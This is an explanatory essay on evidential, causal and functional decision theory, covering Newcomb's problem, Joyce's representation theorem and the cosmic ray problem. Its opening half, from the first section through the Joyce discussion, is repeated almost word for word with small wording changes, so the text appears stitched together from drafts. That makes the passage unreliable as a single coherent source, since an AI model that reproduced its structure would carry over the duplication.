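# World-models and hypotheticals in causal, evidential and functional decision theory

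## Expected utility and the probability of an outcome if an act is chosen

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose between acts when she is unsure of their outcomes. Its central rule is to maximise expected utility. For each act, the agent lists the possible outcomes, gives each a number for how much she values it, multiplies that number by the probability of the outcome if she chooses the act, and adds up the products. She then picks the act with the highest total.

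Three theories accept this rule but interpret "how probable the outcome is if she chooses the act" differently. Evidential decision theory (EDT) goes back to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's book *The Logic of Decision* (1965). Allan Gibbard and William Harper set out causal decision theory (CDT) in 1978, building on a suggestion by Robert Stalnaker. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) proposed the most recent of the three, functional decision theory (FDT). According to that paper, an agent who follows EDT asks which of her acts would be the best news, an agent who follows CDT asks which of her physical acts would cause the best outcome, and an agent who follows FDT asks which output of her decision procedure would cause the best outcome. When an act causes everything that correlates with it, the three questions have the same answer.

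### The student who thinks studying is wasted

An *act* is something the agent can choose, an *outcome* is what may result, and *utility* is a number for how much she values that result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who has an exam ahead of him. He reasons that if he is going to pass, studying is wasted effort, and that if he is going to fail, studying is wasted effort too. So he does not study. A textbook chapter, *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, puts utilities on the four outcomes:

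| | Will pass | Won't pass |
|---|---|---|
| Study | pass, no fun: 1 | fail, no fun: −8 |
| Don't study | pass, fun: 5 | fail, fun: −2 |

Not studying (the bottom row) is better by 4 if he passes and by 6 if he fails. If he assigns passing the same probability p in both rows, the expected utility of not studying is higher by 4p + 6(1 − p), which is positive for every p between 0 and 1.

His mistake is to use the same p twice. To say exactly what he should use instead takes two notions from probability theory. The *joint probability* of two propositions, P(A & B), is the probability that both are true. The *conditional probability* of B given A is the share of A's probability that falls on cases where B is true as well:

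P(B | A) = P(A & B) / P(A), provided P(A) is not zero.

*Conditioning* on A means discarding the cases in which A is false and rescaling the probabilities of the rest so that they sum to one. Suppose the student thinks he is as likely to study as not. He assigns a probability of 0.45 to studying and passing, 0.05 to studying and failing, 0.10 to passing without studying, and 0.40 to failing without studying. His overall probability of passing is 0.55. His probability of passing is 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9 conditional on studying and 0.10 / 0.5 = 0.2 conditional on not studying.

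With 0.55 in both rows, studying scores −3.05 and not studying 1.85. With the conditional probabilities, the order turns round:

EU(study) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1

EU(don't study) = 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6

An older way to avoid the mistake is to keep a single probability for each column and require the columns to be independent of the acts. In Leonard Savage's classic theory, for instance, the agent weights outcomes by the unconditional probabilities of states of the world. According to another textbook chapter, *Decision Theory*, Jeffrey's theory improves on this because it also applies when states and acts are probabilistically dependent.

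But "independent" has more than one meaning, and *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* traces the whole dispute between EDT and CDT to this ambiguity. States and acts are logically independent if every combination of them is possible. They are probabilistically independent if conditioning on the act doesn't change the state's probability, and causally independent if the act has no influence on the state. The states in the student's table are logically independent of his acts, since he might study and fail or not study and pass. But they are not probabilistically independent of his acts and, because studying helps, not causally independent either. His case therefore doesn't require us to decide which kind of dependence caused the problem.

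The two differ for a coin of unknown bias, an example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses to cast doubt on conditional probability as the general reading of "if". If the coin favours one side nine to one and nobody knows which, the probability of heads on the second toss is 0.5. Conditional on heads on the first toss, it rises to 0.82, because the first result is evidence of which side the coin favours, even though the first toss has no effect on the second.

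### Newcomb's problem

In the best-known case in decision theory, the agent's own act corresponds to the first toss. The physicist William Newcomb invented the case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). A predictor who has been right 99% of the time in similar cases put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only box B. The predictor has since left, and box B is already full or empty.

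| | Predictor expected one-boxing (B is full) | Predictor expected two-boxing (B is empty) |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Dollars stand in for utility here, so the agent cares about the money and about nothing else.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the predictor's accuracy independent of the act, so she is right 99% of the time whether the agent takes one box or two. Box B is then full with probability 0.99 conditional on one-boxing and 0.01 conditional on two-boxing. An overall accuracy of 99% would not be enough to fix these probabilities, because a predictor who always guessed "two boxes" would reach it if 99% of people took two boxes, even though her guess would be the same whatever the agent chose.

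The columns of this table are logically and causally independent of the acts, but far from probabilistically independent of them. So each side can accuse the other of repeating the student's mistake. One-boxers can say that two-boxers give the columns the same weights in both rows, even though the probabilities change with the act. Two-boxers can reply that the student was wrong only because studying *changes* his chances. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in the box, so they think the mistake here is to let the weights vary with the act.

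One-boxers and two-boxers also appeal to different kinds of conditional. *Decision and Tenable Conditionals* (Fusco 2024) begins from a remark that David Lewis, a two-boxer, made in 1981. Lewis said that one-boxers are convinced by indicative conditionals: if I take one box, I will be a millionaire. He was convinced by counterfactual ones: if I took only one box, I would be a thousand poorer than I will be with both. Someone facing the boxes can consistently accept both conditionals, but that does not tell her which one to act on, and philosophers still disagree about the answer after more than fifty years.

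### One formula with a gap in it

Part of the reason may be that the disputants have written in different languages. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) puts the lack of a resolution down in part to a fragmented literature, in which authors use different notations, definitions and formalisms and their results are hard to compare. For EDT, CDT and FDT, Yudkowsky and Soares get round this with one formula, adapted from Gibbard and Harper, that all three theories share:

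EU(a) = Σₒ P(a ↪ o; x) · U(o)

Here a is an act from a finite list, U(o) is the utility of outcome o, and the sum runs over all possible outcomes. The letter x stands for whatever the agent has observed before choosing. In Newcomb's problem she observes nothing that bears on the prediction, so we can omit x. P(a ↪ o; x) is the probability of o in the hypothetical situation in which the agent does a after observing x. The hooked arrow is a placeholder for the word "if" and so far has no definition.

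The formula no longer needs states of the world, because each outcome already includes everything the agent cares about. The student has four possible outcomes. If he studies, "pass, no fun" has probability 0.9, "fail, no fun" has probability 0.1, and the two outcomes with fun have probability 0, so the expected utility of studying is 0.1, as before.

For Newcomb's problem the formula shrinks the dispute to a single quantity. Let q₁ be the probability that box B is full in the hypothetical for one-boxing, and q₂ the probability that it is full in the hypothetical for two-boxing. Then

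EU(one-box) = 1,000,000 × q₁

EU(two-box) = 1,001,000 × q₂ + 1,000 × (1 − q₂) = 1,000,000 × q₂ + 1,000

One-boxing has the higher expected utility exactly when q₁ − q₂ is greater than 0.001. Proponents of all three theories agree on the payoffs, the predictor's record and the algebra, but they disagree about whether the contents of the box should differ between the two hypotheticals. CDT makes q₁ − q₂ zero and so recommends taking both boxes, while EDT and FDT make it large and recommend taking one.

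In Fusco's presentation, the evidential and causal formulas for expected utility have the same sum and the same values, and differ only in the probability term. This term is a conditional probability in the evidential formula and the probability of a subjunctive conditional ("if A were the case, S would be the case") in the causal one.

### World-models and hypotheticals

Yudkowsky and Soares describe the agent's reasoning as a procedure. She starts with a *world-model*, M, which represents her beliefs. It might be a full probability distribution, a rough approximation to one, or a collection of hunches. For each act a, she alters a copy of M to represent what the world would be like if she chose a. The altered copy is her *hypothetical* for a. She works out an expected utility from each hypothetical and chooses the act with the highest expected utility.

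A decision theory must specify what M contains and how the agent gets from M to the hypothetical. Under EDT, M is a probability distribution updated on her observations, and she conditions M on the act to get the hypothetical. Under CDT, M also records what causes what, and she gets the hypothetical by an *intervention*, which sets the act from outside and changes only the act's causal effects. Under FDT, M also has variables for the outputs of mathematical functions and records what depends on those outputs. She intervenes on the variable for the output of her own *decision function*, the function from beliefs, goals and observations to acts that her reasoning computes.

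An agent's world-model limits which hypotheticals she can evaluate. The student's figures of 0.9 and 0.2 fit a world in which studying teaches people what they need for the exam, but they fit equally well a world in which the textbook is useless and conscientious people tend both to study and to pass. A world-model that contains only probabilities is the same in both worlds, so an agent who has only that can condition on studying but cannot work out what studying would cause. If her world-model also records what causes what, she can do either.

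An agent whose model M includes causal structure has everything EDT requires and could condition on her act if she wished, so she still has to decide which kind of hypothetical to use. Adding information to M makes more kinds of hypothetical available, but it doesn't show that any of them is the right guide to action. An argument for one of the three theories therefore has to defend both its choice of world-model and its choice of hypothetical.

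### Joyce's representation theorem

A representation theorem is the closest thing available to a proof, from the nature of rational preference, that one of the hypotheticals is correct. Such a theorem starts from constraints on an agent's preferences, for example that if she prefers A to B and B to C, then she prefers A to C. It shows that if her preferences satisfy the constraints, some probability function and utility function give expected utilities that rank the options as she does.

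EDT had a strong representation theorem early on, proved by the mathematician Ethan Bolker. Brad Armendt published one for CDT in 1986, but Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, still considered the lack of an adequate one to be CDT's main foundational shortcoming. He removed this shortcoming by proving a more general theorem, which takes probability and preference under a supposition as basic and does not specify what kind of supposing the agent is doing. With what he calls "proper qualifications", the theorem can serve as a foundation for both EDT and CDT.

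A year later Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, spelled out how little a way of supposing has to satisfy. Write P(X ‖ C) for the probability of X on the supposition that C. There are three conditions:

- P(· ‖ C) obeys the laws of probability.
- P(C ‖ C) = 1, so that whoever supposes C is certain of C under that supposition.
- P(X ‖ C) ≥ P(C & X), so that supposing C never takes away probability that already lay on C and X together.

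Conditioning meets all three of Joyce's conditions for a legitimate way of supposing. So does *imaging*, an operation due to Lewis that moves the probability of each case where C is false to the nearest case or cases where C is true. The two can give very different probabilities, as the biased coin shows. Suppose that the first toss lands heads. Conditioning gives a probability of 0.82 for heads on the second toss. Imaging leaves it at 0.5 if the nearest case is the one where only the first result differs and the coin and the second toss stay as they were. Both numbers are higher than the joint probability of two heads, which is 0.41.

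He then defines the value of a proposition X on the supposition that C:

V(X ‖ C) = Σ_w [P(w & X ‖ C) / P(X ‖ C)] · U(w)

where w ranges over complete ways the world might be. To evaluate an act A, the agent supposes that she does it, which means putting A in place of both X and C. The denominator becomes P(A ‖ A), which is 1, and what remains is

V(A ‖ A) = Σ_w P(w ‖ A) · U(w)

This is the shared formula with the double bar in place of the hooked arrow. It gives EDT's expected utility if the bar means conditioning and CDT's if it means imaging.

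Joyce's case for this form rests on *partition invariance*, the requirement that an act's value not depend on how the agent divides the possibilities. He maintains that any reasonable account of value under a supposition must meet this requirement, and that only his equation does. Many formulas fail it. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Lewis's observation that if one weights outcomes by the plain probabilities of states, and chooses states within which every possibility has the same utility, all acts come out equally good.

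If Joyce is right, evidential and causal theorists do not have rival theories of value. In his words, "all value is news value viewed from some epistemic perspective", where an epistemic perspective is the set of probabilities the agent adopts when she supposes an act. He says they disagree only about which perspective to use. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT is a third way to specify the perspective, which Joyce left open. I think this is the natural extension of his view, but it does not follow automatically.

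## Expected utility and the probability of an outcome if an act is chosen

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose between acts when she is unsure of their outcomes. Its central rule is to maximise expected utility. For each act, the agent lists the possible outcomes, gives each a number for how much she values it, multiplies that number by the outcome's probability if she chooses the act, and adds up the results. She then picks the act with the highest total.

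Three theories accept this rule but interpret "how probable the outcome is if she chooses the act" differently. Evidential decision theory (EDT) goes back to Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965). Allan Gibbard and William Harper set out causal decision theory (CDT) in 1978, building on a suggestion by Robert Stalnaker. Functional decision theory (FDT) is much newer. Yudkowsky and Soares, two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed it as an improvement on both in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). That paper describes an EDT agent as asking which of her acts would be the best news, a CDT agent as asking which of her physical acts would cause the best outcome, and an FDT agent as asking which output of her decision procedure would cause the best outcome. When an act causes everything that correlates with it, all three agents choose alike.

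### The student who thinks studying is wasted

An *act* is something the agent can choose, an *outcome* is what may result, and *utility* is a number for how much she values that result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who has an exam ahead of him. He reasons that if he is going to pass, studying is wasted effort, and that if he is going to fail, studying is wasted effort too. So he does not study. A textbook chapter, *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, puts utilities on the four outcomes:

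| | Will pass | Won't pass |
|---|---|---|
| Study | pass, no fun: 1 | fail, no fun: −8 |
| Don't study | pass, fun: 5 | fail, fun: −2 |

Not studying, the bottom row, is better by 4 if he passes and by 6 if he fails. If he assigns passing the same probability p in both rows, not studying has a higher expected utility by 4p + 6(1 − p), which is positive for every p between 0 and 1.

His mistake is to use the same p twice. To say exactly what he should use instead takes two notions from probability theory. The *joint probability* of two propositions, P(A & B), is the probability that both are true. The *conditional probability* of B given A is the share of A's probability that falls on cases where B is true as well:

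P(B | A) = P(A & B) / P(A), provided P(A) is not zero.

*Conditioning* on A means discarding the cases in which A is false and rescaling the probabilities of the rest so that they sum to one. Suppose the student assigns probability 0.45 to studying and passing, 0.05 to studying and failing, 0.10 to passing without studying, and 0.40 to failing without studying. His probability of studying is then 0.5, and his probability of passing is 0.55. Conditional on studying, his probability of passing is 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9, and conditional on not studying, it is 0.10 / 0.5 = 0.2.

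With 0.55 in both rows, studying scores −3.05 and not studying 1.85. With the conditional probabilities, the order turns round:

EU(study) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1

EU(don't study) = 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6

An older way to avoid the mistake is to give each column a single probability and require the columns to be independent of the acts. In Leonard Savage's theory, for instance, the agent weights outcomes by the unconditional probabilities of states of the world. According to another textbook chapter, *Decision Theory*, Jeffrey's theory improves on Savage's because it also applies where states and acts are probabilistically dependent.

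But "independent" has more than one meaning, and *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* traces the entire disagreement between EDT and CDT to this ambiguity. States and acts are logically independent if every combination of them is possible. They are probabilistically independent if conditioning on the act leaves the state's probability unchanged, and causally independent if the act has no influence on the state. The states in the student's table are logically independent of his acts, since he might study and fail or idle and pass. Because studying helps, they are neither probabilistically nor causally independent of his acts, and his case does not require us to decide which kind of dependence caused the problem.

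The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a coin of unknown bias to cast doubt on conditional probability as the general reading of "if". If the coin favours one side nine to one and nobody knows which side, the probability of heads on the second toss is 0.5. Conditional on heads on the first toss, it rises to 0.82, because the first result is evidence of which way the coin is biased, even though the first toss has no effect on the second.

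### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, the agent's own act corresponds to the first toss. The physicist William Newcomb invented the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). A predictor who has been right 99% of the time in similar cases put the $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would one-box. By the time the agent chooses, the predictor has left and box B is already full or empty.

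| | Predictor expected one-boxing (B is full) | Predictor expected two-boxing (B is empty) |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Dollars stand in for utility here, so the agent cares about the money and about nothing else.

If 99% of people take two boxes, a predictor could be right 99% of the time by always guessing "two boxes", but the agent could learn nothing from her guess. Yudkowsky and Soares rule this out by making the predictor equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers. Box B is then full with probability 0.99 conditional on one-boxing and 0.01 conditional on two-boxing.

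The columns of this table are logically and causally independent of the acts, but far from probabilistically independent of them. So each side can accuse the other of repeating the student's mistake. A defender of one-boxing will say that the two-boxer has given each column the same weight in both rows, although the probabilities plainly shift with the act. A defender of two-boxing will answer that the student was wrong only because studying *changes* his chances. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in the box, so the error here is to let the weights shift with the act.

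One-boxers and two-boxers also rely on different kinds of conditional. *Decision and Tenable Conditionals* (Fusco 2024) begins with a remark that David Lewis, a two-boxer, made in 1981. Lewis observed that one-boxers find indicative conditionals convincing: if I take one box, I will be a millionaire. He relied on counterfactuals: if I took only one box, I would be a thousand poorer than I will be with both. Someone facing the boxes can consistently accept both sentences and still not know which to act on. Philosophers have argued over this question for more than fifty years, and *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* expects no consensus.

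### One formula with a gap in it

Part of the reason may be that the disputants write in different languages. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) puts the lack of a resolution down in part to a fragmented literature, in which authors use different notations, definitions and formalisms and readers struggle to compare their results. For EDT, CDT and FDT, Yudkowsky and Soares get round this with one formula, adapted from Gibbard and Harper, that all three theories share:

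EU(a) = Σₒ P(a ↪ o; x) · U(o)

Here a is an act from a finite list, U(o) is the utility of outcome o, and the sum runs over all possible outcomes. The letter x stands for whatever the agent has observed before choosing. In Newcomb's problem she observes nothing that bears on the prediction, so x can be omitted. P(a ↪ o; x) is the probability of o in the hypothetical situation in which the agent does a after observing x. The hooked arrow is a placeholder for the word "if" and has no definition yet.

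The formula no longer includes states of the world. It doesn't need them because each outcome already includes everything the agent cares about. The student has four possible outcomes. If he studies, "pass, no fun" has probability 0.9, "fail, no fun" has probability 0.1, and the two outcomes with fun have probability 0, so the expected utility is 0.1, as before.

For Newcomb's problem the formula shrinks the dispute to a single quantity. Let q₁ be the probability that box B is full in the hypothetical for one-boxing, and q₂ the probability that it is full in the hypothetical for two-boxing. Then

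EU(one-box) = 1,000,000 × q₁

EU(two-box) = 1,001,000 × q₂ + 1,000 × (1 − q₂) = 1,000,000 × q₂ + 1,000

One-boxing has the higher expected utility exactly when q₁ − q₂ is greater than 0.001. Defenders of the three theories agree on the payoffs, the predictor's record and the algebra, but disagree about whether the contents of the box should differ between the two hypotheticals. CDT makes q₁ − q₂ zero and so recommends taking both boxes, while EDT and FDT make it large and recommend taking one.

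Fusco sets the evidential and causal formulas one above the other. They have the same sum and the same values, and differ only in the probability term. EDT uses a conditional probability, while CDT uses the probability of a subjunctive conditional ("if A were the case, S would be the case").

### World-models and hypotheticals

Yudkowsky and Soares describe the agent's reasoning as a procedure. She starts with a *world-model*, M, which represents her beliefs. It might be a full probability distribution, a rough approximation to one, or a collection of hunches. For each act a, she alters a copy of M to represent what the world would be like if she chose a. This altered copy is her *hypothetical* for a. She calculates an expected utility from each hypothetical and chooses the act with the highest expected utility.

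A decision theory must specify what M has to contain and how the agent gets from M to the hypothetical. Under EDT, M is a probability distribution updated on the agent's observations, and she conditions M on the act to get the hypothetical. Under CDT, M also represents what causes what, and she gets the hypothetical by an *intervention*, which sets the act regardless of its usual causes and changes only what is causally downstream of it. Under FDT, M also includes variables for the outputs of mathematical functions and represents what depends on them. She intervenes on the variable for the output of her own *decision function*, which is the function her reasoning computes from beliefs, goals and observations to acts.

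The hypotheticals an agent can build depend on what her world-model M contains. The student's figures of 0.9 and 0.2 fit a world in which studying teaches people what they need for the exam. They fit equally well a world in which the textbook is useless and conscientious people happen both to study and to pass. A world-model containing only the probabilities is the same in both worlds, so an agent who has only that model can condition on studying but cannot work out what studying would bring about. She can do both if her model also contains the causal record.

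An agent whose model M includes causal structure still has to decide which kind of hypothetical to use. She has everything she needs to apply EDT, so she could condition on the act. A richer M makes more kinds of hypothetical available, but it doesn't show that any of them is the right guide to action.

### Joyce's representation theorem

A representation theorem is the closest thing available to a proof, from the nature of rational preference, that one kind of hypothetical is correct. It starts from constraints on an agent's preferences, for example that if she prefers A to B and B to C, then she prefers A to C. It shows that if her preferences satisfy these constraints, there are a probability function and a utility function whose expected utilities rank the options as she does.

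Ethan Bolker proved a strong representation theorem for EDT early on. Brad Armendt published one for CDT in 1986, but Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, still considered the lack of an adequate result CDT's main foundational shortcoming. He remedied this by proving a more general theorem, which takes probability and preference under a supposition as basic and leaves open what kind of supposing the agent does. With "proper qualifications", as he puts it, the theorem can serve as a foundation for both CDT and EDT.

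A year later Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, spelled out how little a way of supposing has to satisfy. Write P(X ‖ C) for the probability of X on the supposition that C. There are three conditions:

- P(· ‖ C) obeys the laws of probability.
- P(C ‖ C) = 1, so that whoever supposes C is certain of C under that supposition.
- P(X ‖ C) ≥ P(C & X), so that supposing C never takes away probability that already lay on C and X together.

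Conditioning meets all three of Joyce's conditions. So does *imaging*, an operation due to Lewis, which moves the probability of each case where C is false to the nearest case or cases where C is true. The two can give very different results. In the biased coin example, conditioning on heads on the first toss gives a probability of 0.82 for heads on the second. Imaging leaves that probability at 0.5 if the nearest case is the one in which the coin and the second toss stay as they were and only the first result differs. Both numbers are above 0.41, the joint probability of two heads.

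He then defines the value of a proposition X on the supposition that C:

V(X ‖ C) = Σ_w [P(w & X ‖ C) / P(X ‖ C)] · U(w)

where w ranges over complete ways the world might be. To evaluate an act A, the agent supposes that she does it, which means putting A in place of both X and C. The denominator becomes P(A ‖ A), which is 1, and what remains is

V(A ‖ A) = Σ_w P(w ‖ A) · U(w)

This is the shared formula again, with the double bar in place of the hooked arrow. It gives EDT's expected utility if the bar means conditioning and CDT's if it means imaging.

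Joyce's case for this form rests on *partition invariance*, the requirement that an act's value not depend on how the agent divides up the possibilities. Many formulas fail this requirement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis noticed that if one weights outcomes by the unconditional probabilities of states, and chooses states within which every possibility has the same utility, all acts come out equally good. Joyce maintains that any reasonable account of value under a supposition must be partition invariant, and that only an equation of his form is.

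If Joyce is right, evidential and causal theorists do not have rival theories of value. He writes that "all value is news value viewed from some epistemic perspective", where the perspective consists of the probabilities the agent adopts when she supposes an act. He says the two camps disagree only about which perspective to use. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT also fits this account, as another way of setting the probabilities Joyce leaves unspecified. The extension is natural, but it runs into a problem with logical impossibilities. If an agent's decision function outputs one-boxing, then "it outputs two-boxing" is logically impossible. The laws of probability assign it probability 0, while Joyce's second condition requires probability 1 when the agent supposes it. FDT can satisfy both only with a world-model that treats the function's output as an open question, like the result of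 a coin toss.

The theorem gives no reason to prefer one perspective to another. Joyce nevertheless prefers one, holding that a decision rule must take account of what the agent believes her acts will cause, and that these beliefs cannot be analysed into ordinary conditional probabilities. He says in the 2000 paper that he is stating this view without argument.

Even once the perspective is settled, how much any representation theorem proves is also open to doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person so confused about betting that he bets as if heads had a probability of 60%, although his evidence has led him to believe it is 40%. A probability function built from his preferences will give heads 60%. On this reading, the theorem shows that an agent's preferences are as if she maximised expected utility, but not that she should maximise it given what she actually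 believes and values. Joyce partly answers this by placing axioms on the agent's judgements about which things are more likely, as well as on her preferences, so that the probabilities have to fit her actual confidence.

Halpern and Piermont's later paper, *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Making*, shows how to identify a decision maker's causal judgements, and potentially her causal model, from her preferences over interventions. But the theorem assumes that she ranks interventions, so a defender of EDT can accept it and still calculate expected utility by conditioning on acts.

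### Why a hypothetical is not a belief

Yudkowsky and Soares stress that hypotheticals are tools the agent builds from her beliefs, and compare them to notes on scratch paper. An agent who is about to take one box has just built a hypothetical in which she takes both, although she doesn't believe she will and may be nearly certain that she won't. Her two hypotheticals contradict each other, so she could not believe both at once, but she needs both to compare the acts. Her world-model, by contrast, is mistaken if it represents a game of checkers when she is playing chess, and she can discover the mistake. She can never check the hypothetical for an act she rejects, because she doesn't perform that act.

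An agent can consider hypotheticals that differ in the contents of box B without believing she can change the past, contrary to one objection. She varies the contents only in her representation of the situation, and the actual box stays as the predictor left it. It is still fair to ask whether she should vary them when deciding what to do.

The distinction between tool and belief is less clear in CDT. In Gibbard and Harper's version, the probability of an outcome if an act is chosen is the agent's degree of belief in a subjunctive conditional, such as "if I took both boxes, I would get $1,000". She believes the conditional to some degree and may be wrong about it, but she need not believe that she will take both boxes or that she will get $1,000. A causal theorist can therefore judge a hypothetical by whether it matches what would in fact happen.

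FDT cannot use that standard so easily, because a decision function that outputs one-boxing on a given input does so of logical necessity. No possible world exists in which it outputs anything else, so a hypothetical in which it does has no world to match. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictions, and that people manage well enough when they think about how others predict them. They still consider the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning to be FDT's main drawback compared with CDT.

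## Evidential decision theory: conditioning on the act

In *The Logic of Decision*, Jeffrey treats an act as a proposition, something that can be true or false, just like "it will rain tomorrow" or "box B is full". To choose an act is to make its proposition true. Every proposition with a probability above zero has a *desirability*, which is the utility the agent expects if that proposition is true. In Jeffrey's later chapter *Decision*, the formula is

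des A = E(u | A)

Here u is the utility of a complete way the world might be, and E(u | A) is the average of u over the cases where A is true, weighted by their probabilities conditional on A. Under EDT, the agent should choose the available act with the highest desirability.

In terms of the world-model M, des A is the expected utility in the distribution the agent gets by conditioning M on A.

### News value

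Desirability is also called *news value*, because it measures how much the agent would welcome learning that a proposition is true. Ahmed, in *Evidential Decision Theory*, sums up the theory in one instruction: "Do what you most want to learn that you will do." Desirability also applies to propositions that aren't about the agent's acts. Jeffrey points out that someone can prefer a sunny day tomorrow to a rainy one while knowing that she can't influence the weather.

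News values combine by averaging. Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, gives Jeffrey's rule for two propositions that cannot both be true:

des(A or B) = des A · P(A | A or B) + des B · P(B | A or B)

Suppose a walker values a sunny day at 10 and a dull but dry one at 4, and thinks a dry day has a 75% chance of being sunny. Her news value for "it will be dry" is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 = 8.5. If the forecast for sunshine improves, this news value rises, although the values she gives to sunny and dull days haven't changed.

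*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* argues for EDT from this rule. If desirabilities average in this way, an act's evidential expected utility is the desirability of the proposition that the agent does it. Under EDT, she should then pick the most desirable thing she can do, and a causal theorist has to say that it is sometimes rational to pick something less desirable. Causal theorists accept this, replying that desirability in Jeffrey's sense measures how good the news of an act would be, while the aim of choosing is to bring about good results.

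An EDT agent's causal beliefs can still affect her choice by affecting her probabilities. For example, a student may expect to pass an exam if he studies because he thinks studying helps. But given his conditional probabilities, their causal explanation makes no further difference to what EDT recommends. In Ahmed's account, an option matters for what it indicates, whether it causes that thing or is merely a symptom of it.

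The textbook chapter counts this as another advantage because probabilistic independence has an exact definition, whereas philosophers disagree about what causation is. Bertrand Russell wanted to remove the word "cause" from philosophy.

### The calculation for Newcomb's problem

To apply EDT to Newcomb's problem, the agent needs a probability for each combination of act and box. Let r be her probability, before she decides, that she will take only box B. The predictor is right 99% of the time whichever act the agent chooses, so the four probabilities are:

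| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | 0.99r | 0.01r |
| Take both boxes | 0.01(1 − r) | 0.99(1 − r) |

To build the hypothetical for one-boxing, she discards the bottom row and divides the top row by its total, which is r. The r cancels, leaving probabilities of 0.99 for a full box and 0.01 for an empty one. For two-boxing she discards the top row and divides the bottom row by 1 − r, which leaves 0.01 and 0.99. The expected utilities are

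EU(one-box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

EU(two-box) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

and she takes one box. Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for one-boxing in their EDT calculation, but this is a misprint. They give the correct $990,000 when they apply FDT to the same probabilities.

The predictor can be far less accurate than this without changing EDT's advice. If p is her accuracy for both acts, box B is full with probability p in the hypothetical for one-boxing and 1 − p in the one for two-boxing. With these payoffs, one-boxing comes out ahead when the two probabilities differ by more than 0.001:

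p − (1 − p) > 0.001

p > 0.5005

So EDT recommends one-boxing whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. At 51%, one-boxing has an expected value of $510,000 and two-boxing $491,000. A causal theorist finds this hard to accept, since the agent gives up a guaranteed $1,000 because of a predictor only slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

The threshold is so low because box A holds only a thousandth of what box B may hold. With other stakes it can be much higher. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which two suspects must each confess or stay silent. Each gets one year in prison if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets eight years. A suspect who is 80% confident that her partner will choose as she does expects 4 years if she confesses and 2.4 if she stays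 silent, so EDT advises silence. It does so only when she is more than two-thirds confident that their choices will match. CDT advises her to confess however confident she is, because her choice doesn't affect her partner's and confessing shortens her own sentence whatever her partner does.

### Acts with probability zero

The r in the Newcomb table cancels, so EDT recommends the same act whether the agent thinks she will probably one-box or probably two-box. But the table has to contain r, because the agent cannot condition on an act unless her distribution assigns it a probability. An agent who follows Savage's theory does not need probabilities for her own acts.

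If r is 1, the agent is certain that she will one-box. The bottom row of her table is then all zeros, so conditioning on two-boxing would mean dividing by zero. Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of EDT leaves out acts with probability zero, so she considers only one-boxing, and does it. If r is 0, she two-boxes for the same reason.

Yudkowsky and Soares credit Spohn with observing that extreme enough prior probabilities can make an EDT agent do anything, whatever else she knows. Their simplest example is a choice between a $1 bill and a $100 bill. An agent who is certain that she will take the $1 has no hypothetical in which she takes the $100, so she takes the $1 and her prediction turns out to be correct.

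Better information about herself makes it harder for an agent to compare her options by conditioning on them. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, consider a deterministic agent in a deterministic world. A sufficiently accurate description of that world gives probability zero to every act the agent will not perform. An agent with such a description cannot use conditioning to compare her options, because only one of them has a probability above zero.

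### The cosmic ray problem

Yudkowsky and Soares devised the cosmic ray problem to show that the theory can't be repaired by insisting that no act has probability zero, even though some freak event could always make the agent do any given act. An agent must again take $1 or $100. There is a tiny probability that a cosmic ray will hit her and make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done. If she learns that this has happened, she must have a $1,000 hospital check-up.

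Suppose that, according to her world-model, she takes the $1 unless a ray hits her, and that the chance of a ray is one in a million. Taking the $100 now has a positive probability, so she can condition on it. But a ray has hit her in every case where she takes the $100. She calculates

EU($100) = 100 − 1,000 = −900

EU($1) = 1

and takes the $1. The size of the chance makes no difference. However little probability lies on taking the $100, conditioning scales it up to one, and all of it lies on cases with a ray.

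She only makes this mistake if she is extremely sure of herself. Let s be the probability that she would take the $100 if no ray hit her, and let ε be the probability of a ray, which is independent of what she would otherwise do. Then

P(ray | $100) = (1 − s)ε / [s(1 − ε) + (1 − s)ε]

When s is zero, this is 1. If s is one in a thousand and ε is still one in a million, it is about 0.001, so the expected hospital bill is about $1 and taking the $100 is worth about $99. She is better off taking the $100 once s exceeds roughly nine in a million.

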